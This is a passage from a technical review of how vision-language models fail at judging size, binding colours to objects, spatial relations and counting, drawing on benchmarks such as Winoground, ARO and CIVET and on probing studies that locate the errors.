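Cluttered scenes seem to be harder. *SpatiaLab* has 252 multiple-choice questions on size and scale, and the best of the seven proprietary models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 54.4%. GPT-5-mini scored 44.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.7%, and both did worse on size than on any of the benchmark's other five categories.

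There is less evidence on size than on count or position. Researchers have tested how well current models count anywhere from one to 200 dots, but no comparable test gradually changes the ratio between two sizes. The SpatialTunnel size test covers only models of up to seven billion parameters. Zou and Marttinen tested larger and newer models, but only open ones.

### Estimating size in centimetres

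Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, asked models for real measurements, such as the height of a microwave. A single photograph doesn't determine the answer, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. A model has to combine the picture with knowledge of how large such objects usually are. The researchers measured the objects in 70 everyday scenes with a tape measure and wrote 331 questions about them. They also used 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object from an existing dataset. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true measurement.

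| Model | Everyday scenes | Nine kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with the picture | 39.3% | not tested |
| ChatGPT 5.5, without the picture | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with the picture | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with the picture | 30.8% | 38.9% |

On the everyday scenes, none of the 12 open models did better with the picture than ChatGPT 5.5 did without it. ChatGPT 5.5 may have learned more about the usual sizes of objects, so the picture could still have helped the open models. The six-point gap is also not much larger than the margin of error.

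Meivar and colleagues altered the pictures to find out what the models based their answers on. They first hid everything except the object being asked about, then showed a different object from the same scene without changing the question. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell by 20.3 points, so its answers depended on which object was visible. The researchers also enlarged and shrank the object, so that its image was 2.3 times as long in one version as in the other. The models' estimates changed, but not consistently in the same direction. The researchers also bent the picture as a distorted lens would, which disturbs the perspective, but this made little difference. The models seemed to recognise the object and estimate its usual size, making little use of the scene's geometry.

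*Metric-Bench* (2026), a test of measurements in indoor scenes, also reports low scores for how close the models' estimates were: 39.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 37.8% for GPT-5-mini and 34.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A model that relies on objects' usual sizes will misjudge the size of a child's bicycle or an unusually large mug. None of these benchmarks has a separate set of objects that are unusually large or small for their kind, like *CounterCount*'s set of animals with an unusual number of legs.

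## Colour, material and which object has which property

Detecting that a picture contains something red is recognition. Assigning the red to the right object is binding, which *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects in a scene with several of them. If a picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, a model needs binding to choose between these captions:

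- The cube is red and the ball is blue.
- The cube is blue and the ball is red.

Suppose a model scores a caption T by adding up how strongly the picture I shows each of its words:

s(I, T) = Σ_w m(I, w)

Here w runs over the words in the caption. Both captions contain the same words, so the two sums are equal for every picture. The same problem arises if m depends only on which colours and shapes occur in the picture, because a picture of a blue cube and a red ball then gets the same score as one of a red cube and a blue ball. The model could recognise both colours and both shapes perfectly and still have to guess which shape has which colour.

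*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) attributes the difficulty to how a model represents objects. A separate internal signal for every combination, such as "red cube", would prevent mix-ups, but the number of signals grows quickly. The four shapes, six colours and three surface settings of the CIVET benchmark would need 72. Using one signal per property takes only 13, and it also works for combinations the model has never seen. But when two objects are in view, the signals for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" are all active at once, so the model needs another way to match each colour to its shape. The paper argues that the errors models make with several objects are evidence that they represent properties separately.

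### Recognising one property

CIVET's basic set tests only recognition, because each scene has a single drawn object. Rizzoli and colleagues asked for the object's shape, colour or sheen and listed the possible answers. The cyan column gives F1 scores, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Model | Shape | Colour | Cyan only | Sheen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 60% |
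| Molmo 7B | 100% | 98% | 96% | 59% |
| CLIP | 95% | 95% | 82% | 49% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 98% | 88% | 56% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 97% | 76% | 2% | 64% |
| Chance | 25% | 17% | – | 50% |

All five models recognised shapes almost perfectly, and three did nearly as well on colour. LLaVA-NeXT 13B almost never identified cyan and was also weak on blue and magenta, with an F1 of 74% on each. Rizzoli and colleagues suggest that its CLIP image encoder is partly responsible, since CLIP was also weakest on cyan and blue. But CLIP scored 82% on cyan on its own, so much of the necessary information must be in the encoder's output. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT also did much better than the larger one, so a bigger language model did not help.

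Sheen is the closest CIVET comes to testing material. Models had to say whether an object was matte or glossy, and the best score was only 14 points above chance. Rizzoli and colleagues tested people only on position, so it is unclear how easily a person would notice the gloss as drawn.

### Naming how one object differs

SalBench, the benchmark in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, tests whether a model can name the property that makes one object stand out from many similar ones. Its 2,514 synthetic images are 7 × 7 grids in which the odd object differs in colour, size or orientation. Its 2,001 photographs show everyday objects, and the correct answer can be one or more of orientation, colour, focus, shape, size, location and pattern.

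The scores are F1, averaged over the possible answers.

| Model | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 86.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.7% | 32.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 16.3% | 24.5% |

On the synthetic images, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 17%, so LLaVA's result shows no ability to tell the three properties apart. In 84% of the photographs, the odd object differs in colour, sometimes along with other properties. The baseline is higher here, since a model that listed all seven properties for every photograph would score about 33%. Qwen2-VL-7B did no better than that, and GPT-4o scored only about 15 points higher.

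Finding the odd object was probably not the main difficulty, since GPT-4o's scores changed by less than one point when the prompt gave the object's coordinates. Some errors on photographs may be disagreements about words, because people could also differ on whether a striped shirt among plain ones stands out by its colour, its pattern or both. The main results include no human score that would settle this.

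### Winoground's paired captions

Binding involves pairing at least two things. For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts wrote pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order and found a stock photograph for each caption. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Of the 400 items, 141 swap objects, 233 swap words such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions, and 26 do both. Winoground therefore tests binding in a broad sense that includes relations as well as properties.

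The table shows some of the first results. The text score is for choosing captions, the image score is for choosing images, and the group score requires all four choices to be right.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| UNITER, large | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
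| LXMERT | 19.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

None of the 12 models in the study beat chance on the image or group score. A model can fall below chance if it scores the same image higher for both captions, because it then fails every time, while random guesses sometimes succeed. This happened most clearly when both photographs came from the same series and looked alike, and most models then had a group score of zero.

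CLIP's group score was 38.5% on the 26 items that swap both objects and relations, compared with about 6% on each of the other two types. Many of the 26 items change what the words refer to, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire". The two photographs show different things, so recognising what is in them can be enough to match the captions. Thrush and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture another model, ViLT, linked to the words. ViLT highlighted a brown dog just as strongly for "white dog" as for "brown dog".

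### Items that need other skills

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, argue that many Winoground items test something besides binding. One requires counting to three and eight and knowing which number is odd. Another requires reading the French words for "hot" and "cold" in the pictures. In 38 items, a necessary detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text.

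Some captions are also ambiguous. All ten people who judged "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" accepted it for both pictures in its item, although the experts had matched it to only one. People judged one image and one caption at a time, so they couldn't use the other picture to work out the intended meaning.

Diwan and colleagues found 171 items with none of these complications. If the extra skills explained the failures, models should do well on those items. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gives group scores for newer dual encoders on both sets:

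| Model | All 400 items | The 171 items |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The cleaner items were barely easier, so the objection doesn't explain why dual encoders fail. It matters more for strong models, whose remaining errors could come from the unusual items.

Some older models failed at a step before binding. Diwan and colleagues pooled all 800 images and had the models search for the one that fitted each caption. LXMERT ranked the right image in its top two for only 10.1% of the captions, so it often failed to find even the right pair. CLIP ranked the right image in its top two for 54.4% of the captions, but first for only 32.9%. The gap between CLIP's two figures is closer to what a binding failure would produce, since the two images in an item usually contain the same things.

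### ARO and the "bag of words"

Winoground is too small and varied to measure one kind of binding precisely. ARO, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has more than 50,000 test cases in three groups:

- **Attributes:** 28,748 cases in which two objects exchange properties, so that a crouched cat and an open door turn into an open cat and a crouched door.
- **Relations:** 23,937 cases in which two objects exchange roles, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog".
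- **Word order:** an ordinary caption and four versions with the words rearranged.

BLIP scored 88% on attributes, X-VLM 87%, FLAVA 73% and CLIP 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the models scored lower on relations. BLIP averaged 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs, while CLIP averaged 56% and 61%. BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a picture of a horse eating grass.

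Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that these models often behave like "bags-of-words", responding to which words a caption contains and largely ignoring their order. This describes well how little the order mattered, but it is too strong if taken literally. A true bag of words would score 50% on relations, and FLAVA scored 25%, so it must have systematically picked the wrong order. In the word-order test, where guessing would score 20%, CLIP picked the intact caption 46% of the time for COCO pictures and 59% for Flickr30k pictures.

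CLIP's preference for intact captions doesn't prove that it used the pictures, because a phrase like "the open cat" is odd even without a picture. The work on SugarCrepe had already found that text-only models could exploit such clues in ARO. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested six generative models on 500 questions with options such as "the pants are wearing the man". The models scored 66–95% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. With one of the two prompts, Idefics2 scored higher on the grey image (95.2%) than on the photograph (89.8%).

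Tests that pair two pictures with two captions, such as ColorSwap, where the captions have swapped colours, avoid this weakness because each caption is right once. CLIP's group score on ColorSwap was 12.0%, but Zhu and colleagues found that it chose the correct overall pairing of images and captions 77.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A bag-of-words model could not beat chance on that measure, so CLIP's similarities contain some information about which object has which colour, though too little to outweigh its general preference for one caption or image.

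### Generative models

Zhu and colleagues also tested two generative models, using the probability of a "Yes" as the matching score. These are the original group scores, where chance is 16.7%:

| Model | Type | Winoground | ColorSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | Dual encoder | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| SigLIP-L16 | Dual encoder | 13.0% | 37.0% |
| SmolVLM-256M | Generative | 7.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 69.8% | 91.1% |

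GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and newer flagship models appear to have no published group score on Winoground, so the table may understate what the best models of 2026 can do. The best Winoground result before GPT-4.1 was 58.8%, from GPT-4V with specially tuned prompts. SmolVLM, with only 256 million parameters, matched CLIP-B16 on Winoground and scored below SigLIP-L16 on both benchmarks, so generating text is not enough to make a model good at binding properties to objects.

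The type of training may still matter. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2023) describes a bias in which a model attaches a colour to the wrong object because it strongly associates that colour with something else in the picture. For instance, a model shown a lemon and an eggplant could call the lemon purple. The bias was common in models with contrastive training, even when they also learned to generate text. A model trained only to generate text showed little or none of it.

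GPT-4.1's high score on ColorSwap suggests that it can usually tell which of two objects has which colour. Scenes with more objects are harder. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* notes that accuracy drops noticeably when objects are crowded or share features, as when a picture contains a red cube, a red ball and a blue cube. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, report that generative models persistently fail on scenes with several objects. Fine-tuning the models to point at the objects one at a time eliminated the binding errors, which suggests that they could recognise the features but had assigned them to the wrong objects.

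### Properties compared with relations

In CIVET, both the dual encoder and the generative models were much better at recognising colours than at judging the relative position of two shapes. CLIP scored 95% on colour and 20% on relative position, while Qwen2-VL scored 99% on colour and 46% on relative position.

BLIP was much better at binding, which means assigning properties to the right objects, than at handling relations, but CLIP was poor at both. Chodavarapu's benchmark tests generative models with three-option questions. The wrong options for a colour question include the colour of another object in the picture, so a model can't just choose any colour it sees.

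| Model | Colour, with image | Colour, grey image | Spatial relations, with image | Spatial relations, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.2% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.0% | 40.0% | 42.6% | 33.8% |
| Idefics2-8B | 77.1% | 54.3% | 41.9% | 39.9% |

Including the photograph raised scores by 22 to 39 points on colour questions but by at most nine on spatial ones. Three newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still scored only 40–51% on the spatial questions. Some of the gap between colour and spatial results may come from the pictures, because the colour questions use photographs from one collection and nearly all the spatial questions use another. Nobody checked the automatically generated questions by hand. A differently worded prompt also raised LLaVA-1.5's colour score from 56.2% to 73.3%.

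The gap between properties and spatial relations is much smaller in EmojiGrid, the benchmark Zhou, Zhang and colleagues present in *Beyond Counting*. Its pictures are grids of emoji, and its questions about properties cover facial expressions and accessories as well as colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on properties and 81.3% on spatial relations, and GPT-4o scored 57.1% and 54.2%. Of the 25 generative models, 15 did better on properties and 10 on relations. People also did slightly better on properties (94.0%) than on relations (90.5%). The gap may be smaller because fine details of small emoji are harder to recognise than the colour of a large shape.

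All these results come from finished models, so they show which tasks are harder but not which ability develops first. Bugliarello and colleagues tested two fusion models, ALBEF and X-VLM, every 10,000 steps during training. The models' scores on spatial relations rose gradually, while counting improved briefly and then got worse. The study has no separate curve for colour, so it can't show whether the models learned properties before relations.

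## Where in the model the errors arise

A vision-language model may get an object's size, position or number wrong because of its training captions, its training objective, its vision encoder or its language model. The table shows what evidence would help tell these sources apart.

| Possible source | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Captions seldom state the fact | Clear captions that state it raise scores | Scores stay low despite many such captions |
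| The objective doesn't require the fact | With the same captions, scores rise once the wrong options differ only in that fact | Scores stay low even then |
| The vision encoder loses the fact | Probes can't find it in the encoder's output | A probe finds it there |
| The language model doesn't use the fact | A probe finds it in the encoder's output, but the answer is wrong | The answers are as accurate as the probe |

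Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, if captions rarely mention position, the encoder may never learn to represent it. A linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. A probe that succeeds has usually been trained on labelled examples of exactly that task, which the language model may not have seen.

### How often captions mention position

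Kamath and colleagues counted how often twelve spatial expressions appear in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion English image-caption pairs from the web. Researchers used this collection to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Many matches, such as "under $25", did not describe position, so the second column excludes them.

| Expression | All matches per 100,000 captions | Spatial matches only, per 100,000 |
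|---|---|---|
| in front of | 108 | 86 |
| behind | 98 | 49 |
| above | 90 | 42 |
| under | 270 | 10 |
| on the left | 6 | 4 |
| to the left of | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All twelve | 641 | 219 |

All twelve together make up about 0.2% of the captions, and "to the left of" appears in only about one caption in 200,000. Kamath and colleagues suggest that people leave out positions that seem obvious or unimportant. Someone might describe a kitchen as messy, for example, without saying which side of the knife the fork is on. People may also choose looser words, such as "next to".

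The captions that mention position are often poor training data. Some use "left" to mean the viewer's left, and others use it to mean the left of a person in the picture. One caption describes star trails above and below the celestial equator, which isn't visible in the photograph. Another mentions a bus "right behind you", but the picture is a meme with no bus. In other captions, such as one about a house above water, the preposition is easy to guess without the picture.

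One experiment suggests that word frequency matters. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of the captions, about four times as often as all twelve expressions together. Kamath and colleagues tested whether two OpenCLIP models could tell which object was further away in about 200 of their tabletop photographs. The models averaged 52% when the captions used "behind" and 67% when they used "in the background", where guessing would score 50%. The image vector doesn't depend on the caption, so it must have contained some information about depth, or at least a clue such as height in the picture. The researchers found no other common word that they could test this way.

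A collection this large can still contain many examples of rare words. Kamath and colleagues extracted four million pairs whose captions contained the spatial expressions and trained CLIP further on them. Its average score on their three benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 42.2%, compared with 41.7% for guessing. More captions of this quality were therefore not enough, although clearer ones might have helped. The analysis covers only position, so it doesn't show how often captions state sizes or numbers.

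### Whether contrastive training requires the fact

Peng and colleagues blame the objective, because nouns alone are enough to match a random batch. The formula for CLIP's loss supports this. Suppose a model recognises every object but can't judge size, and m captions in the batch fit the objects in a given image. The best the model can do is to divide its probability equally among those m captions:

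loss = −log(1/m) = log m

Suppose a model matches images to captions by their objects and ignores size. If only the right caption in the batch names an image's objects, the loss is zero, and learning about size can't reduce it. If the batch also contains the same caption with a different size word, the model can't tell the two apart, and the loss is about 0.69. If that happened for one image in a thousand, ignoring size would add only about 0.0007 to the average loss.

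Contrastive training teaches a model the distinctions it needs to match images with captions in the same batch. Kamath and colleagues note that a batch of 32,000 pairs may well contain several breeds of dog, so a model has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like. But the batch is very unlikely to contain two captions that differ only in a preposition.

SPEC's retraining experiment fits the argument. Further training with the ordinary contrastive objective left CLIP's image-to-text score at 32.2%, while training on hard negatives raised it to 64.3%. But the hard-negative training also used new captions, which always stated a size, position, number or presence correctly, so the experiment can't show whether the objective or the captions mattered more.

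Kamath and colleagues came closer to changing only the objective. They kept their four million web captions and added a copy of each with the preposition reversed, so that the model had to tell the two apart. CLIP couldn't learn the task. Its training loss stayed at 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed captions, and it averaged 40.1% on the benchmarks. The loss was similar for the true and reversed captions, so the researchers concluded that CLIP could narrow the batch down to those two but not choose between them. But under the usual formula, choosing at random between two captions would give a loss of only 0.69, so a loss of 5.0 suggests that something else also went wrong in training.

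The two experiments suggest that a stricter objective helps only if the captions are reliable. A model can't learn the difference between "behind" and "in front of" from captions that don't describe where objects are. Peng and colleagues also used hard-negative images, which may have helped.

A model trained to write captions should in principle have to learn prepositions, because it must predict every word. CoCa is trained on this task as well as on contrastive matching, yet it scored 29.4% on the staged What'sUp photographs, while a version of CLIP scored 31.0%. This is only weak evidence that contrastive training isn't the sole cause of the errors, because Kamath and colleagues tested CoCa by its matching scores, which may not reflect what it learned from writing captions.

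### Counting stones on a Go board

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of where counting fails. The researchers trained a very small model from scratch, which let them control exactly which numbers appeared in its training text and pictures.

The task was to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards with 19 × 19 positions. Each board also had white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the model couldn't estimate the answer from how full the board looked. Each stone was the size of one image patch, so every position on the board had its own vector.

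The model had a vision encoder and a language decoder with two layers each. Training had two phases:

1. The decoder learned to count a given character in a sequence of 361 characters, with answers from 0 to 99.
2. The whole model learned to count stones on boards with 0 to 49 black stones, while continuing to practise on text up to 99.

The model had learned to write "75" when counting text, but its training included no pictures of 75 stones. It wrote numbers one digit at a time, so it didn't need a new word for such numbers. In the tests, it counted text perfectly up to 99, but it counted stones perfectly only up to 49, after which its accuracy dropped to 0%.

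To find out whether the encoder had missed the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe f on the encoder's output. For the vector zᵢ at each position, the probe gives 1 if it detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers trained it only on boards with up to 49 black stones and added up its outputs:

N_H = Σᵢ f(zᵢ), for i from 1 to 361

They compared this "hidden number" with the true number, N_G, and the model's answer, N_P:

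vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

If a board has 75 black stones, the probe finds all 75, and the model answers 49, then the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26. The researchers found that the vision gap stayed at zero on boards with up to 120 stones, while the language gap jumped as soon as there were 50. The wrong answers were mostly 49, small numbers such as 5 and 6, or blanks.

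A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model was counting with the stones' vectors, the researchers hid the vectors of one to five stones from its attention, the mechanism that determines which vectors it draws on. If it was, its answer should fall by exactly the number of hidden stones. It nearly always did when they hid up to three stones, and did so about three quarters of the time when they hid five. But the test used only boards with up to 49 stones, where the model could already count, so it doesn't show how the model used the vectors on the larger boards, where it failed.

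The phrase "hidden number" also overstates what the probe detects. The probe detects individual stones, and the researchers add up the detections. An exact total shows that the encoder marked every stone, but not that any part of the model represented the number 75.

A comparison task gives better evidence of that. The model received a board and a list of characters and had to answer whether the number of stones matched the number of characters. It had trained on this task with boards of up to 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it had some information about quantities that it couldn't name. A rough estimate would be enough to reject pairs with very different numbers. Accuracy started to decline in the middle of that range and was at chance for boards with 100 or more stones.

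Pang and colleagues explain the failure with a "fractured magnitude hypothesis", which holds that the model represents number separately for pictures and for text, with no general link between the two. As further evidence, they removed the decoder's attention heads, the parallel units that each direct attention differently, to find which ones each kind of counting needed. The two sets had no head in common in 73.6% of cases. But the decoder had only four heads, so if each kind of counting needed one head, picked at random, the two would differ 75% of the time. The 73.6% figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many heads each kind of counting needed.

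### The same test on a full-sized model

Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. They scaled each stone to fill exactly one image token and asked the model to reason step by step. Its accuracy fell with more than five stones, was close to chance above eight, and approached zero by 15. It still counted characters in text correctly more than half the time.

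The probe again found nearly all the stones, with an average vision gap of less than 0.1. It was 99.4% accurate on the encoder's output and more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model, then declined slightly in the last 20 or so. This is good evidence that Qwen3-VL's encoder didn't cause the errors on these boards. Prior expectation is also an unlikely cause, because a Go board has no usual number of black stones.

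Qwen3-VL may have failed for a different reason than the small model. The small model had never trained on pictures with 50 stones, whereas a commercial model like Qwen3-VL has very probably trained on many pictures with nine or more objects. The researchers also didn't report Qwen3-VL's results on the comparison task, so its mistake could lie in adding up the stones rather than in putting a number it already had into words.

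Pang and colleagues conclude that more data won't be enough and that models need a design or training method that unifies the two kinds of number. Their experiments don't test this. The small model was always right in the range where it had labelled pictures, so training it on larger boards might extend that range. It also failed at counting text beyond 99, so its failure to go past its training wasn't specific to pictures. The two strongest Gemini models in *Give the Model a Finger* counted up to 150 dots with about 80% accuracy or better, so at least some vision-language models can handle large counts, though hidden reasoning may have helped.

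The boards were also unusually easy for the encoder, because stones don't overlap and each one lines up with a single token. In a photograph of apples in a crate, the encoder might miss some of the apples, and the researchers acknowledge that their study leaves out such errors. They tested only one full-sized model because the other open models they tried couldn't count reliably even below ten.

### Does the encoder lose position?

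*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used probes to compare counting with position. The images came from PaintSkills, a set of computer-generated scenes, and showed either one to four objects or two objects in one of four arrangements (left, right, above or below). Chance accuracy is 25% for both tasks.

| Model | Counting: probe on encoder | Counting: written answer | Position: probe on encoder | Position: written answer |
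|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 96.6% | 82.0% | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0% | 81.0% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 93.1% | 73.8% | 50.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.4% | 81.2% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

The counting results agree with the Go-board study, since the probe did better than the written answers for every model. For position, the probe was right only about half the time, so Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the information.

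The LLaVA-1.5 results contradict that conclusion. A language model can't recover information about a picture that the encoder has discarded, yet the 13B version answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. A language model without the pictures scored 25.6%, so the 13B version wasn't just guessing from the wording. The probe probably underestimated the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the patches before applying it, which makes it harder to tell where each object is in the picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the patches separately.

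The researchers attribute LLaVA-1.5's better answers to its later training, in which about 35% of the examples concern spatial arrangement. By comparison, Kamath and colleagues found that 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B do. The researchers suggest that LLaVA-NeXT did worse because its share was lower, at about 26%, but that seems a small difference to explain a drop from 63.0% to 37.6%.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the encoder. It tested four existing vision-language models that combine different frozen encoders with the same language model, and compared each full model with a direct readout of its encoder. The six tasks included judging which of two marked objects is nearer, where chance accuracy is 50%, and finding the same point in two pictures of a scene, where it is 25%.

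| Encoder | Depth: readout | Depth: full model | Depth: full model, blank image | Points: readout | Points: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 63.2% | 24.6% |
| CLIP | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 53.2% | 18.1% |

The full model using CLIP's encoder judged depth barely better from the picture than from a blank image. The depth readout had an advantage because the researchers trained a small network on indoor photographs with measured distances. The readout for matching points needed no training, only a comparison of the encoder's vectors at the marked points, and it still did far better than the full models.

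Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause in three steps. First, they applied their readouts to the connector and the layers of the language model. The information mostly survived, with the largest losses in the final layer. Next, they trained extra input vectors as an ideal prompt, which improved the answers only slightly. Finally, they trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on nearly all the tasks. On the point-matching tasks, it also increased the model's attention to the marked points.

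The study covers depth and matching rather than left and right, and it mainly uses small models from before 2025. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with their language models, showed similar drops. Fu and colleagues also caution that current encoders aren't good enough for every visual task.

A language model can compensate for a weak encoder, but it can also fail to use the output of a good one. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked some of the attention inside three models with CLIP-based encoders and found that the language model could compensate for the resulting weaker visual features. So a model's answer, right or wrong, doesn't prove how clear the encoder's output was.

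The clearest evidence on where existence errors arise comes from CLIP. Pokhrel and colleagues removed most of CLIP's errors on negated captions without changing the image vectors, so those errors arose on the text side.

### What attention studies add

Several studies examine where in the language model information about position is lost. *Beyond Semantics (2025)* traces spatial errors to the image vectors, whose magnitudes are so large that they mask the signals encoding each patch's position when the model computes attention. Rescaling the vectors improved results on spatial tasks without harming the recognition of meaning.

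*Attention in Space* (2026) finds that few attention heads are involved in spatial reasoning in any of the model families it examines. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy and strengthening them raised it, so they affect the answers. The study doesn't examine the other parts of each layer, which could also matter.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes how information about an object's position might reach the answer. The model represents the word naming an object as an internal vector and attaches to it a "spatial ID", a component that carries the object's location. Wrong IDs led to wrong answers, and the paper attributes them either to a weak vision encoder or to poor integration of image and text. Chandhok and Fu disagree over these same two explanations.

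Models can attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families often had reliable visual evidence internally but underused it. Highlighting the regions that received attention in the deeper layers improved accuracy without training. A similar change improved counting only slightly on *CounterCount*'s altered pictures.

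### Sorting errors one at a time

A model's overall score may combine errors from different sources, so Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues classified each error individually in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026). They asked four open models factual questions about pictures of people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, such as where a pictured insect comes from.

For each picture, the researchers first checked whether the model recognised the subject, which meant saying yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. If the model recognised the subject but answered the factual question incorrectly, they asked again with the name in the question. The table gives the range across the four models.

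| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, and was right only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most failures came after recognition. The researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer without the picture, so the remaining questions were harder than ordinary ones.

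Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model began its answer. The image tokens best predicted whether the model would recognise the subject, while the last tokens of the prompt best predicted whether it would then answer correctly. This suggests that signs of the two kinds of failure appear in different tokens. The researchers stress that their categories describe how a model behaves under these tests and don't establish the cause of each error. The questions also depend on factual knowledge, so the percentages can't be applied to size, count or position.

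Replacing the picture with an accurate description is another way to separate the sources of error. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, did this for physics and geometry problems with diagrams. Given a description written by a person, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had got wrong with the diagram. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of its own, so most of its failures had another cause, such as poor reasoning. In geometry, the five models solved between 33% and 58% of the problems they had missed.

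For spatial relations, the same method points to a failure before the reasoning begins. Llama 3.2 did far better on TableTest's fill-in task when given sentences than when given pictures, and the models in *CueClash* were almost always right when given the objects' coordinates. Neither result shows whether the encoder failed to represent the layout or the language model failed to read it. Testing that would require a probe that keeps the image patches separate, applied to the same models and pictures.

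## What raises the scores

Contrastive training may neglect size, position and number because nouns are enough to match a random batch. Peng and colleagues therefore put hard negatives into CLIP's batches. They trained an existing CLIP model for another 1,000 steps to minimise

L = L_clip + λ · L_hn, with λ = 0.2

L_clip is the usual contrastive loss on 2,048 image-caption pairs from the web. L_hn covers 768 examples from SPEC's own image pipeline. For image i, its first half is

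−log [ e(Iᵢ, Tᵢ) / (Σⱼ e(Iᵢ, Tⱼ) + Σₖ e(Iᵢ, Hₖ)) ]

Here e(I, T) = exp(a · s(I, T)), the Tⱼ are the ordinary captions in the batch, and the Hₖ are the hard-negative captions. The second half of the loss does the same for each caption, with hard-negative images. If all three of the sheep's captions are in the batch, a model that can't distinguish sizes has a loss of at least log 3, or about 1.1, for each picture of the sheep.

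The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for image-to-text matching and then for text-to-image. The last column gives the retrained model's image-to-text improvement over chance, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

| Subset | CLIP | Retrained CLIP | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute size | 42.5 / 36.1 | 68.9 / 60.7 | 53% |
| Relative size | 34.4 / 33.4 | 40.3 / 44.1 | 10% |
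| Absolute position | 12.6 / 12.3 | 30.6 / 34.2 | 22% |
| Relative position | 28.0 / 26.6 | 46.6 / 46.9 | 29% |
| Existence | 58.3 / 51.2 | 83.4 / 53.1 | 67% |
| Count | 25.1 / 23.2 | 55.6 / 57.8 | 50% |

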